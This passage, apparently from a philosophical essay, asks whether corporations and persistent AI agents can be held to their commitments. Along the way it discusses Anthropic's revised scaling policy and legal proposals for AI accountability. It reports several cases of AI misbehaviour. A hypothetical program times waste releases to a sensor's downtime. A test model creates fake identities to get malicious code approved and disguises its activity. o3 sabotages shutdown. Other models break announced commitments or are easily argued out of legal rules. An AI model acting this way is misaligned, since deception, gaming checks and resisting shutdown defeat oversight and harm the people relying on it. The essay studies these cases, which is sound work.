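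Outside pressure had mixed effects. Companies were less likely to fail or drop their targets in countries with a freer press. But in countries with carbon pricing or mandatory environmental disclosure, fewer companies met their targets and more dropped them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that where missing a target has worse consequences, companies have more reason to quietly drop it beforehand.

Companies faced little penalty for failure, yet 61% met their targets. This is less encouraging than it may seem, because the figure relies on the companies' own reports, and companies with 2020 targets already had better environmental records than others in the survey. Health care and financial firms, which emit relatively little, met their targets most often, while energy and materials firms did so least often. This pattern would fit companies keeping the promises that were easy to keep, but that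 explanation is incomplete, because more ambitious targets were no more likely to fail.

The companies that admitted failure provide better evidence of commitment. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that fell short, and 26 of them acknowledged the miss. They volunteered bad news that hardly anyone else would have noticed, as Southmill requires its auditor to do. They were a minority, but they had no reason to do this under the credibility formula.

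Climate targets have become normal for large companies. Jones (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed one in 2025, and warns that many targets are at risk.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety procedures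 fall behind.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped this commitment. Its main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks it had hoped for. Anthropic (2026) added that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings and wanted to make its decisions more transparent. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for regular risk reports, external review and a safety roadmap.

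Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he foresaw that he would be tempted, and a company that commits itself to pause can likewise foresee that stopping will look least attractive when rivals are close behind.

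The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything, and many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. Critics also asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

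Whether Anthropic broke a pledge, in Pettit's sense, depends on which excuses it gave up in 2023. Anthropic said that pausing alone would do less good than it had thought. This is a changed-mind excuse, since Anthropic did not claim that it had misread its own intentions or was unable to pause. If the commitment was an avowal, Anthropic was free to change its mind, and it revised a policy. If it was a pledge, Anthropic broke it, even though it announced the change in advance. If Anna had promised to come to the party on Saturday, calling on Thursday to say she had changed her mind would be considerate, but she would still be breaking her promise.

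The text of the policy suggests an avowal, because it leaves room for a change of mind. As GovAI notes, the first version included a commitment to update the policy regularly. Version 2.0, in October 2024, also said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

The commitment's purpose suggests that it was a pledge. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is difficult, and it was foreseeable in 2023 that competitors might not stop. If the commitment was always going to lapse whenever competitors continued, it gave outsiders little more than a forecast of what Anthropic would later think best. But Anthropic used the language of commitment, and people had reason to rely on it. GovAI says that such frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

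On balance, Anthropic revised a policy that many people had taken for a pledge. The wording supports reading it as a policy more clearly than critics allow, but it doesn't fully excuse the company. If Anthropic knew that people were counting on a pause and let them keep counting on it, Scanlon's account of promises implies that it owed them more than notice of a new version.

No court could enforce the commitment, so Anthropic had only its reputation to weigh against the risk of falling behind in a race. It had also made the commitment to the public at large, so no particular person could demand that it be kept or agree to release the company from it. Unlike Southmill, Anthropic kept the power to release itself, and it had published three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

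## The parallel between corporations and AI agents

Every company described so far has kept or broken its word through people. Merck's staff ship the tablets, and Anthropic's executives decided to rewrite its policy. According to Premise 5 of the argument from corporations, persistent AI agents could meet the same conditions of organisation and external accountability. An AI agent may have nobody inside it, so defending the premise requires a reason to think this makes no difference.

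### Three kinds of hardware

List argues that agency can run on at least three kinds of hardware: biological in people and animals, electronic in robots and AI systems, and social in companies, courts and states. He takes the phrase "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who described voting systems and other institutions as computations that people carry out. In this sense, a purchasing department is a program that its clerks run. List concludes that a group agent is an AI system built out of people, and that corporate responsibility is therefore already a case of AI responsibility.

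His argument for extending it to electronic systems goes roughly like this:

1. An agent is fit for responsibility if it meets the conditions of normative judgment, knowledge and control.
2. Some companies meet these conditions, so artificial agents can meet them.
3. The conditions don't mention hardware, and nothing about electronics prevents a system from meeting them.
4. So an electronic system could be fit for responsibility too.

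Companies give step 3 less support than they seem to. Even if we call them AI systems, they are made up of people who could tell right from wrong before they joined. A company's founders only have to connect those people's judgments, while AI engineers have to build moral judgment out of parts that have none.

List credits two forerunners. In 1992, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum discussed legal personhood for AI and pointed out that the problem of how to punish a machine was not new, since criminal law already applied to corporations, which are not human either. In papers from 2014 and 2017, Migle Laukyte used versions of List and Pettit's conditions to argue that AI systems could be responsible.

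### Harms that nobody answers for

Some people want to hold AI systems responsible because they fear that otherwise nobody will be. Much of this debate goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which argued that learning machines upset the usual way of assigning blame. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias then imagines an office lift that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. Nobody misused the lift and no part of it failed. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do because it had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

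Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. List uses a more exact definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A responsibility gap occurs when:

1. a merely minimal agent, one that can act but doesn't itself bear responsibility, does something;
2. nobody else is fully responsible for it; and
3. a normal person who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

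Suppose the paper company has a learning program control the valves that release its waste water. The program has to keep costs down without setting off the town's pollution alarm. It learns that the alarm's sensor is switched off for cleaning at four every morning, and it starts releasing untreated water then. A human operator who did this would be to blame, so the third condition holds. But the second fails, because the company told the program to avoid the alarm when it should have told it to keep the water clean.

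Now suppose the engineers did tell it to keep the water clean, as measured by the same sensor, tested it for a year and brought in outside inspectors, and it still found the trick. It would then be much harder to find a person who deserves the full blame. List says that people are responsible for what a company or an AI system does only if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the agent that did it. All these people may have been careful, and any blame they deserve may add up to less than the operator would have deserved.

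Responsibility gaps are probably rarer than Matthias suggests. List thinks unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anyone, and he seems right. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open is responsible if it bites someone, even though he couldn't predict whom. Matthias himself accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported recent unauthorised and sometimes illegal actions by their models. According to Fourie, nobody has ascribed these actions to any particular agent, including the companies and the developers who set up the tests. This does not by itself establish a responsibility gap, because whoever set up a test had a design role in List's sense, and the company had authorised the test.

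Even a real responsibility gap would not make the AI system responsible. As List says, a hurricane doesn't become responsible for the damage it does just because nobody else is. To be responsible, the system must meet the three conditions itself.

### List's rule

List proposes similar rules for companies and AI systems in high-stakes settings. Society would decide which settings count, and his examples come from medicine, finance and war. Regulators would let a company operate in these settings only if it has procedures that make it fit to be held responsible, and it may also need assets or insurance to pay for any harm. Regulators would allow an autonomous AI system only if the system itself is fit for responsibility or somebody takes full responsibility for what it does. List wants to stop people from escaping blame by saying that "the algorithm did it".

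List describes two ways to build a system that can make moral judgments. Engineers could write moral rules into it, which makes the system easier to check in advance, but philosophers have found it extremely difficult to state morality as rules. Engineers could instead train it on many examples of good decisions. This may come closer to human judgment, but the system's reliability is harder to verify. List also mentions Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which would record a robot's sensor readings and internal states as a flight recorder does. Investigators could consult these records as a court consults a company's minutes.

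If nobody can build such a system, List suggests strict liability, as in the food industry. The system's owner or operator would pay for any harm it caused, even if they had done nothing wrong.

Michael Da Silva criticises both parts of List's rule in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*. He calls the demand for moral AI too onerous. Doctors injure and misdiagnose patients even in the best hospitals, and a program that diagnosed better would save lives even if it couldn't tell right from wrong. Regulators could test it and take it off the market if it proved dangerous. List can reply that the rule would allow this program if someone accepted liability for it, so the real dispute is about liability.

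Da Silva has a stronger case there. The rule is meant for situations where nobody is fully responsible, yet it makes somebody legally responsible for everything. This seems especially unfair when all of society benefits from the program. He adds that an AI system's mistaken military strike could do far more harm than occurs in cases where the law already accepts strict liability. For medical AI, he prefers no-fault insurance, which would compensate injured patients without blaming anyone.

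Insurance suits accidents better than promises. If a paper company's program released untreated water, an insurer could pay for the dead fish. But the company had promised the town a clean river, and the town also wants somebody to explain what happened and change the program, which the insurer hasn't promised to do.

Da Silva also doubts that there is an obvious person to take over an AI system's liability. Companies have directors who agreed to take on legal duties, but the programmers of an adaptive medical tool may lose touch with it once it is on the market, and the hospital that buys it can't follow every change. The most plausible scheme he can think of makes the people who already answer for a company also answer for what its AI systems do. This works for the paper company, which chose to use the program and profits from it. But then the company, not the program, would owe the town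 the clean river. List's rule is therefore a way to protect the public from AI agents without giving those agents any commitments of their own.

### Members and makers

A company is made up of its members, whereas an AI system's designers cause it to exist but aren't part of it. List argues that this difference makes an AI system more clearly separate from people than a company is. List and Pettit needed the discursive dilemma to separate a company's views from its members' opinions. They would not need such an argument for an AI system, because its states don't depend on anybody's current opinions. List compares the designers to parents, who help shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

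The comparison between developers and parents fits some AI systems better than others. Grown children leave home, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it or switch it off. A parent with that much power over an adult child would share much more of the blame.

Bhargava and Velasquez use a mortgage example to illustrate how an AI can be independent of its programmer. A racist programmer writes a program that approves loans along racist lines, and the program keeps doing so after he gives up his racism. By contrast, they think a group whose members had all given up their racism would begin to remove its racist policies. This contrast is a little too sharp, because a group's lending rule can also outlast the beliefs behind it until somebody thinks to check.

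Bhargava and Velasquez object to the whole comparison between companies and AI because the usual arguments for and against punishing companies depend on companies having human members, which AI systems lack. Examples are the arguments that punishment encourages shareholders to supervise managers and that it hurts innocent employees. But Bhargava and Velasquez leave open whether AI systems can be responsible. They even think it may be easier to argue for AI responsibility directly, since an AI system has no members who could force it to act.

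They are more doubtful about what holding an AI system responsible would achieve. They say that infecting a driverless car with a virus to punish it for killing somebody would make about as much sense as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado. When a court fines a company, by contrast, somebody suffers, usually the shareholders. This is a serious problem for the half of premise 5 about external accountability, but not for the half about organisation, because whether a system can judge, know and control what it does doesn't depend on who suffers when a court punishes it.

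Another objection concerns conversability, or openness to reasons. If a company's openness to reasons comes entirely from its members, an AI system has no members to provide it. List replies that an agent can be open to reasons in many ways, and that what matters is whether one can reason with the agent as a whole. An AI system would need a different mechanism from a company's.

Companies can't support this reply, because every company that responds to reasons has people in it who do. Human beings are better support, because a person can follow an argument even though none of their neurons can. Openness to reasons therefore doesn't have to come from parts that already have it. Haugeland's followers could answer that the difference is that a person also cares about getting things right.

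The disagreement becomes sharper if Southmill, the paper company whose rules let only the town release it from its pledge, gradually replaces its staff with AI agents. They take over the water laboratory, then the finance department, and finally the posts of auditor and directors. The rule depended on officers who took it seriously, and those officers are now software. Suppose the new auditor reports missed stages that no outsider could have discovered, and the new board treats the question of stopping as closed. Both sides would expect the river to get clean, but a functionalist will say that Southmill is as committed as before, while a follower of Haugeland will say that only the committed behaviour remains.

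Philosophers have begun to discuss such mixed organisations. Analogies between AI and group agents were one of two themes at *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a University of Oxford workshop in July 2025. David Storrs-Fox spoke there on whether a mixed group of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), the University of Helsinki philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't carry part of the responsibility as members of a mixed group either. On their view, Southmill would have fewer responsible members after each replacement, and eventually none.

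### Values that somebody else installed

Hakli and Mäkelä deny that robots can be responsible mainly because of where a robot's values come from. Their 2016 paper, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, begins with groups. A group's members choose its purpose and its decision procedure, and they carry out everything it does. Even when the group reaches a view that its members don't share, they wanted a procedure that could produce such views. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that it would be unfair to hold the group responsible in its own right.

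They acknowledge that this argument doesn't apply to a robot that acts without continuous human control, so they offer another. They grant that engineers might one day give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, but argue that its history would still matter. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works at philosophy twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented but, after years of reflection, values many other things more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth Ann's values. Beth now works like Ann and, if she thinks about it, approves of her new life. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

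Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is in Beth's position. It had no earlier values for anyone to remove, but Mele says an agent created with values it can't get rid of is also under compulsion. Even a robot that learns needs some goal to start from, such as a reward to maximise, and it can't choose to drop that goal.

People don't choose their upbringing either, so the argument may rule out human responsibility too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that outside influence doesn't undermine an agent's autonomy if the agent can shed the values it was given. They imagine a boy whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, gives up almost everything he believed and becomes a peace activist.

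The reply preserves the soldier's responsibility only if we ignore what made him change. He presumably gave up his father's values because he minded causing suffering, and he may have been unable to stop minding it. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that compulsion doesn't need an agent behind it, so it could come from evolution as easily as from an engineer. Everybody has some inborn concerns they didn't choose and can't drop. If one such concern undermines responsibility for everything that grows out of it, nobody is responsible for anything. If it doesn't, a robot that started with something as general as a child's curiosity might also be responsible. The argument is stronger against a system whose makers installed specific conclusions, as the brainwashers did with Beth.

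A corporation does fairly well on the same test, because it can change its purpose through its own procedures. The March of Dimes did this when it turned from polio to birth defects. Hakli and Mäkelä, however, would say that the members made the change rather than the organization.

Their argument also applies less to promises than to blame. Suppose Beth, after the brainwashing, signs a contract to deliver a manuscript by June to a publisher who doesn't know she was brainwashed. In June her old values return. She understood the contract when she signed it, and the publisher has relied on her. Most people would probably think she still owes the publisher something, even if they sympathised with her. They would think differently if the dean were the publisher, because he would be profiting from values he had installed. An AI agent's promises to its own developer would be suspect for the same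 reason, but its promises to a town would not necessarily be.

### What current agents can do

So far the question has been what an AI agent could be like. Current agents already go a long way towards meeting List's three conditions for agency, namely beliefs, goals and action based on both. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, treat agency as a matter of degree. Their profile of an agent has seven dimensions:

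- representing its surroundings
- having goals
- forming expectations
- making decisions
- planning
- learning
- doing all this without outside control

A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a low agency profile. AI agents built on language models have a much higher one because they can form and evaluate plans and set their own subgoals, although people still set most of these agents' final goals.

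An AI system can be an agent even if people set its goals, just as a company can be an agent when its founders set its goals. It can also be an agent if it acts only when prompted, as many systems do. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. A company's board that meets once a month is also idle between meetings, for longer than most AI agents are.

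Whether AI systems have beliefs is more controversial. List notes that a language model may give inconsistent answers when different people ask or when the wording changes, which is a reason to doubt that the answers reflect stable beliefs. But he also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who in 2023 found components inside language models that reliably encoded places and dates, however the researchers worded the prompt. List applies the same test to AI systems as to companies, asking whether we can explain what they do without mentioning beliefs and goals. A thermostat doesn't qualify as an agent because a mechanical explanation is simpler.

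Fourie describes an incident that easily passes this test. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute was testing the cybersecurity skills of Mythos 5, a then unreleased Anthropic model. To achieve its assigned goal, the model researched the maintainers of some software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When somebody challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. It is hard to explain this behavior without saying that the model wanted the code approved and had some idea of what the maintainers would believe.

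Enactivists disagree. According to Fourie, Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros conclude that language models are not agents because an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, and regulate its exchanges with the world. But a company that exists to build one bridge would have trouble meeting the same requirements, since the law draws its boundary and its founders set its purpose. The objection applies to companies as much as to AI, so it doesn't break the parallel between them.

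Something can also be an agent without being responsible. Fourie distinguishes legal agency, the ability to change rights and duties by acting, from moral agency, and classifies kinds of agent by how widely people accept that they have each.

| | Legal agency | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|
| An adult human being | conventional | conventional |
| A company | conventional | contested |
| An AI system | controversial | controversial |

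Fourie doubts that any AI system meets the standard for moral agency. Of the three conditions for responsibility, knowledge is the easiest for a language-model agent to meet, since it can read the relevant documents faster than any board. It is less clear whether such an agent can make normative judgments. Mythos 5's attempt to look harmless suggests that it could tell what other people would object to, although it used this ability to hide its conduct when it should have stopped. Hiding its conduct doesn't show that it lacked the capacity for normative judgment, just as few people concluded that Arthur Andersen couldn't understand rules because its staff shredded documents.

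Of these conditions, researchers could test control most directly. On List's account, an intention controls an action if the action would not have happened without it and would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. The same idea applies to moral judgments. Researchers could give an agent the same task many times, sometimes adding a fact that makes the obvious method wrong. For example, the obvious method might be to open a valve, and the added fact might be that the valve leads to a beach where children swim. If the agent notices this fact, says that opening the valve would be wrong and opens it anyway, its judgment is not controlling its action.

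## What would hold a persistent AI agent to its word

Suppose an AI agent trading as Heron offers to monitor the river below a paper mill. It promises the town council to have the water tested every week for ten years and to publish every result. Heron keeps its own files, sends its own invoices and pays a driver to collect the samples. In the third year, the results stop appearing.

If the paper company had made this promise, the council could rely on five things. The company would still be recognisably the one that made the promise, and it would have a record of it. It would own property that a court could seize. It would have a board to make decisions and officers to answer the council's letters. It would also be a legal person, so the council could sue it. Premise 5 holds in practice only if Heron can have these five things, or something that does the same job.

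### Which agent made the promise?

A company's registration number identifies which company signed a contract, even if its staff have since changed. Heron has no such number. It consists of a language model, instructions, stored memories and the passwords to its accounts, and its operator can change any of these without changing the others.

| What happens to Heron | Closest event in a company | Effect on the promise |
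|---|---|---|
| The operator starts twenty copies | It hires twenty clerks | Every copy remembers promising, and each may leave the sampling to the others |
| The operator swaps in a newer model | All the staff change overnight | The promise survives if the new model gets the files and acts on them |
| The developer retrains the model | A new board has other priorities | Heron may remember the promise but no longer tend to keep it |
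| The memory store is lost | The minutes burn | Only the council still knows what Heron promised |
| The operator deletes Heron | The company closes | Nobody is left to do the tests |

Merck's promise outlasted the executives who approved it, so a new model need not end Heron's promise either. Retraining is more troubling because outsiders can't see it. When a company gets a new board, the council can find out who the directors are and ask whether they will honour the pledge. Deletion also leaves the council worse off than a company's closure would, because a company normally has to deal with its creditors before it closes, while an operator can delete Heron in a few seconds.

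Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects an agent's act to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity picks out the agent itself, as a lasting unit with a coherent set of goals. They think the law needs both, because people who use agents can't watch everything the agents do, so penalties must sometimes influence an agent directly. Penalties can do that only if they reach whatever has the goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame for what either does. If the other twin doesn't care about her sister, punishment never deters her. If the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them succeeds, one can take the punishment while the other carries on.

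Twenty copies of Heron could resemble either pair of twins. If they all pursue the same aim, the others lose little when the copy that skipped the tests is barred. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-concern to their copies. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers also told the models that they would never run again, which makes a shutdown sound more serious whether or not a model cares about its copies.

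### Remembering the promise

Heron can't keep a promise it has no record of. *Empty Commitments* (2026) looks at promises that outlive a conversation, such as a reminder tomorrow or a message when a job finishes. Developers rarely tell a model what will persist after its turn ends, so it may promise a reminder it has no means of sending. It may also have the right tool but never use it after making the promise. Either way, the user is left with a false belief about the future, and anyone who checked the agent's set-up when it made the promise could have known the belief was false.

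An agent in this position can't use Pettit's practical excuse. If Anna promises to come to the party and then breaks her leg, she is excused, but not if she knew her leg was already broken when she promised. Heron may not have known what it could do, but its operator could have found out.

This is the easiest of the five conditions to meet. The operator could set up a calendar outside the model that starts a copy of Heron every Monday, gives it the text of the promise and reports to the council if no result arrives. The calendar would do the job of Southmill's internal auditor, and it would keep working if the operator changed the model.

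### Nothing to lose

Under the credibility formula, a promise is credible only if the expected penalty and the loss of reputation together exceed the gain from breaking it. Suppose Heron would save $70,000 by dropping the tests for the remaining seven years, and the council would have a 60% chance of winning $200,000 in damages. The expected penalty is $120,000 if Heron can pay. If Heron owns nothing, the expected penalty is zero, and the loss of reputation alone would have to exceed $70,000.

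Heron's reputation is worth the difference between what it can earn under its old name and under a new one. If clients pay a proven agent $100,000 more over seven years than they would pay an unknown one, Heron has reason to keep testing. If they pay newcomers just as much, Heron can quit and return under a new name without losing income. ValuJet had to buy another airline to get a clean name, but Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting a new copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a false corporate one.

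Clients could protect themselves by giving unknown agents only small jobs, though this would also hurt honest newcomers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes similar sanctions for agents that collude. A platform could lower their scores so that they win fewer valuable transactions, or restrict their access to the network, instead of fining them. Both sanctions depend on an agent's bad record staying with it when it changes its name.

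A deposit avoids this difficulty. If Heron had placed $120,000 with a bank at the start, a 60% chance of losing it would cost $72,000 on average, slightly more than Heron could save by stopping. The council would not need to know whether Heron and Kingfisher were the same agent. But somebody has to provide the money, and Heron can own a deposit only if the law lets it own property.

### How agents treat promises and penalties

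The formula assumes that an agent weighs gains against losses. Researchers have begun to test whether language models do.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine models play six simple games, each played once. They told each model what it had publicly announced it would do and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. In one game, each player has five tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. If three players all announce that they will contribute everything and then do so, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one of them secretly contributes nothing, that player ends up with 10 and the others with 5.

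In groups of three to five players, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29% for a small Qwen model to 68% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Models departed from their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain at the group's expense. Most models seldom mentioned in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

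These figures are weaker evidence about promising than they seem. The researchers assigned the announcements rather than letting the models make them, and told each model to maximise its payoff. There was no penalty for breaking a promise and no later round in which reputation could matter. Under those conditions, the formula predicts that an agent will break a promise whenever keeping it would lower its payoff. The results also depend heavily on the game. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that every model it covers almost never breaks commitments in some games and almost always breaks them in others. In one game, a Llama model announced that it would order the expensive dish, then ordered the cheap one, in 98.4% of trials. This left the diners better off, because they were splitting the bill.

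Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested penalties in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* They had twelve models each act as a purchasing assistant at an invented company and asked them to order toner cartridges. A state regulation required purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the size and likelihood of the fine, and ran each combination 25 times.

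When Okamoto and colleagues stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it did so 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it went back to 100%. So Gemini behaved like Southmill until they mentioned a small fine, and then like Northmill. They compare this to a study of day-care centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, however, complied every time under the same small fine.

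In this experiment the company, not the model, would pay the fine, yet the fine still changed what some models did. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to influence agents through their owners. However, some agents might comply less if a council published a weak penalty than if it published none.

The experiment also bears on whether an agent has anything like a board. At the paper company, a foreman in a hurry can't release the company from a contract. Okamoto and colleagues found that the models were easy to talk out of the rule. When they phrased the rule as information instead of a command, mentioned a small fine and had an employee plead a deadline, each of the twelve models complied with it at most 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked fully restored compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash.

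The result suggests that an agent's word is unreliable if anyone who can type to it can reopen the question, though newer and stronger models may resist better, and a regulation in a prompt isn't quite a promise. An operator could use a payment system that rejects uncertified suppliers, whatever the model decides. Companies have a similar safeguard when they require two signatures on a cheque.

### Who answers today

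In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

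*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case alongside *Mobley v Workday*, in which an American judge in 2024 let a claim proceed that a company selling AI screening of job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The defendant in all three cases was a company rather than an AI system.

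No legal system seems to treat AI systems as persons. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, find that the law classes them as objects wherever it has ruled on their status. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, described AI personhood in May 2026 as still theoretical. Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, as did Utah in 2024. A 2025 bill in Ohio would also bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

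In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay think existing law can handle an agent like Heron without making it a person. They point out that contract law has never depended on what people privately intend. In *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia farmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to take him seriously. American statutes on electronic contracts extend the idea to software. A contract can bind a company even if no human reviewed it, because the company's decision to use the software for business counts as its intent.

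On this view, Heron's promise binds the operator who put Heron to work, so the council should sue the operator. That works as long as the council can find the operator. Petrin thinks the law leaves real gaps only where everybody took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable, or where an offence requires an intent that no person had. A broken promise will seldom fall into either gap, since a business that lets an agent make promises can foresee that the agent may break some.

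Finding the operator may be harder. Blycha and colleagues observe that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to log in, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a public register in which every agent is an object tied to one or more legal persons, whose permission it needs to act.

### The ship and the corporation

An AI agent may have no operator to find. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Following Haugeland, they understand a person as a participant in a community, and they treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart. A legislature could therefore let Heron make contracts and suffer penalties without giving it a vote or deciding whether it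 is conscious. Heron would need what they call an address, a stable name under which people could find it, communicate with it and sanction it. A public register or a cryptographic identifier could provide one.

Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their precedent. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. They suggest that a court could likewise seize an AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

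Alexander and colleagues reply that arresting a ship doesn't make it a person. American courts have heard cases with names such as *United States v 422 Casks of Wine*, and nobody thinks the casks had duties. Such a case gives the court power over a thing in which absent or unknown people have an interest. The comparison also fits software poorly, because arresting a ship works only if there is one of it, while an agent whose software the court has seized may have a copy running elsewhere. Seizing the agent's money would be more effective. Even then, the ship is a precedent for securing a debt, not for making a promise, because people incur the debts that a ship secures.

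Arbel and colleagues prefer a corporate form, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans named in a public record would own it, and AI systems would run it. The A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would act only through a secure digital key, which its human owner would first give to an AI manager. The manager could then issue limited permissions to other agents. For example, one copy of Heron might be able to read the test results, and another to spend up to $100 on sample bottles. The council's bank would check the key without needing to know which copy was using it. Whatever an agent did under the A-corp's key would count as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp couldn't blame a rogue copy.

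This gives Heron a lasting legal identity, but it doesn't ensure that one coherent set of goals lies behind the name. Arbel and colleagues expect that coherence to develop by itself. AI systems need computing power and money to achieve anything, so a manager that controls an A-corp's resources will share the key only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose the wrong agents will lose their money and disappear. The managers would also avoid lawsuits, since paying damages would leave less to spend on their goals. Arbel and colleagues stress that none of this requires an AI system to care about its own existence.

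The argument works best for agents with long-term goals. If Heron's goal is to satisfy the council's next annual review, it has no use for money left over after the review, so a later fine won't influence it. The paper company that plans to close its mill in the seventh year has the same problem. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, at least at first, so an A-corp with little property would also be hard to deter. They note that courts can sometimes make owners pay, for instance when the owners have put too little money into the company.

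*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a scheme that keeps people closer to the agent. An AI system would act through an operating company with a fixed purpose, owned by a holding company that people control. Heron's company, for example, might exist only to monitor rivers. The holding company would carry ultimate liability, and people could withdraw the system's legal powers if the arrangement went wrong. Karsten Brensing is developing a pilot with limited companies in the European Union. The scheme addresses a concern raised by the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who warned that companies run by algorithms would help people escape responsibility. It leaves open whether the system is conscious.

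### Responsibility without retribution

The Singapore law professor Simon Chesterman thinks legislatures could make AI systems legal persons but should not do so at present. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) warns of "responsibility without retribution". If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect damages from the car, which would be useless if the car owned nothing. Chesterman also rejects the comparison with companies, because a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to people. Even an AI system's makers may not understand what it does, and they could use it to avoid blame.

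Chesterman would instead require developers to keep their systems traceable, supervise them strictly and set aside money for possible harm. A deposit for Heron would fit with this. He also accepts that companies could be set up to house AI systems, as long as any limits on liability are transparent and the usual corporate rules apply. His position is close to that of Brensing, whose holding company is meant to stop people from hiding behind the system. The schemes differ mainly in who would owe the council the tests and whose money the council could reach.

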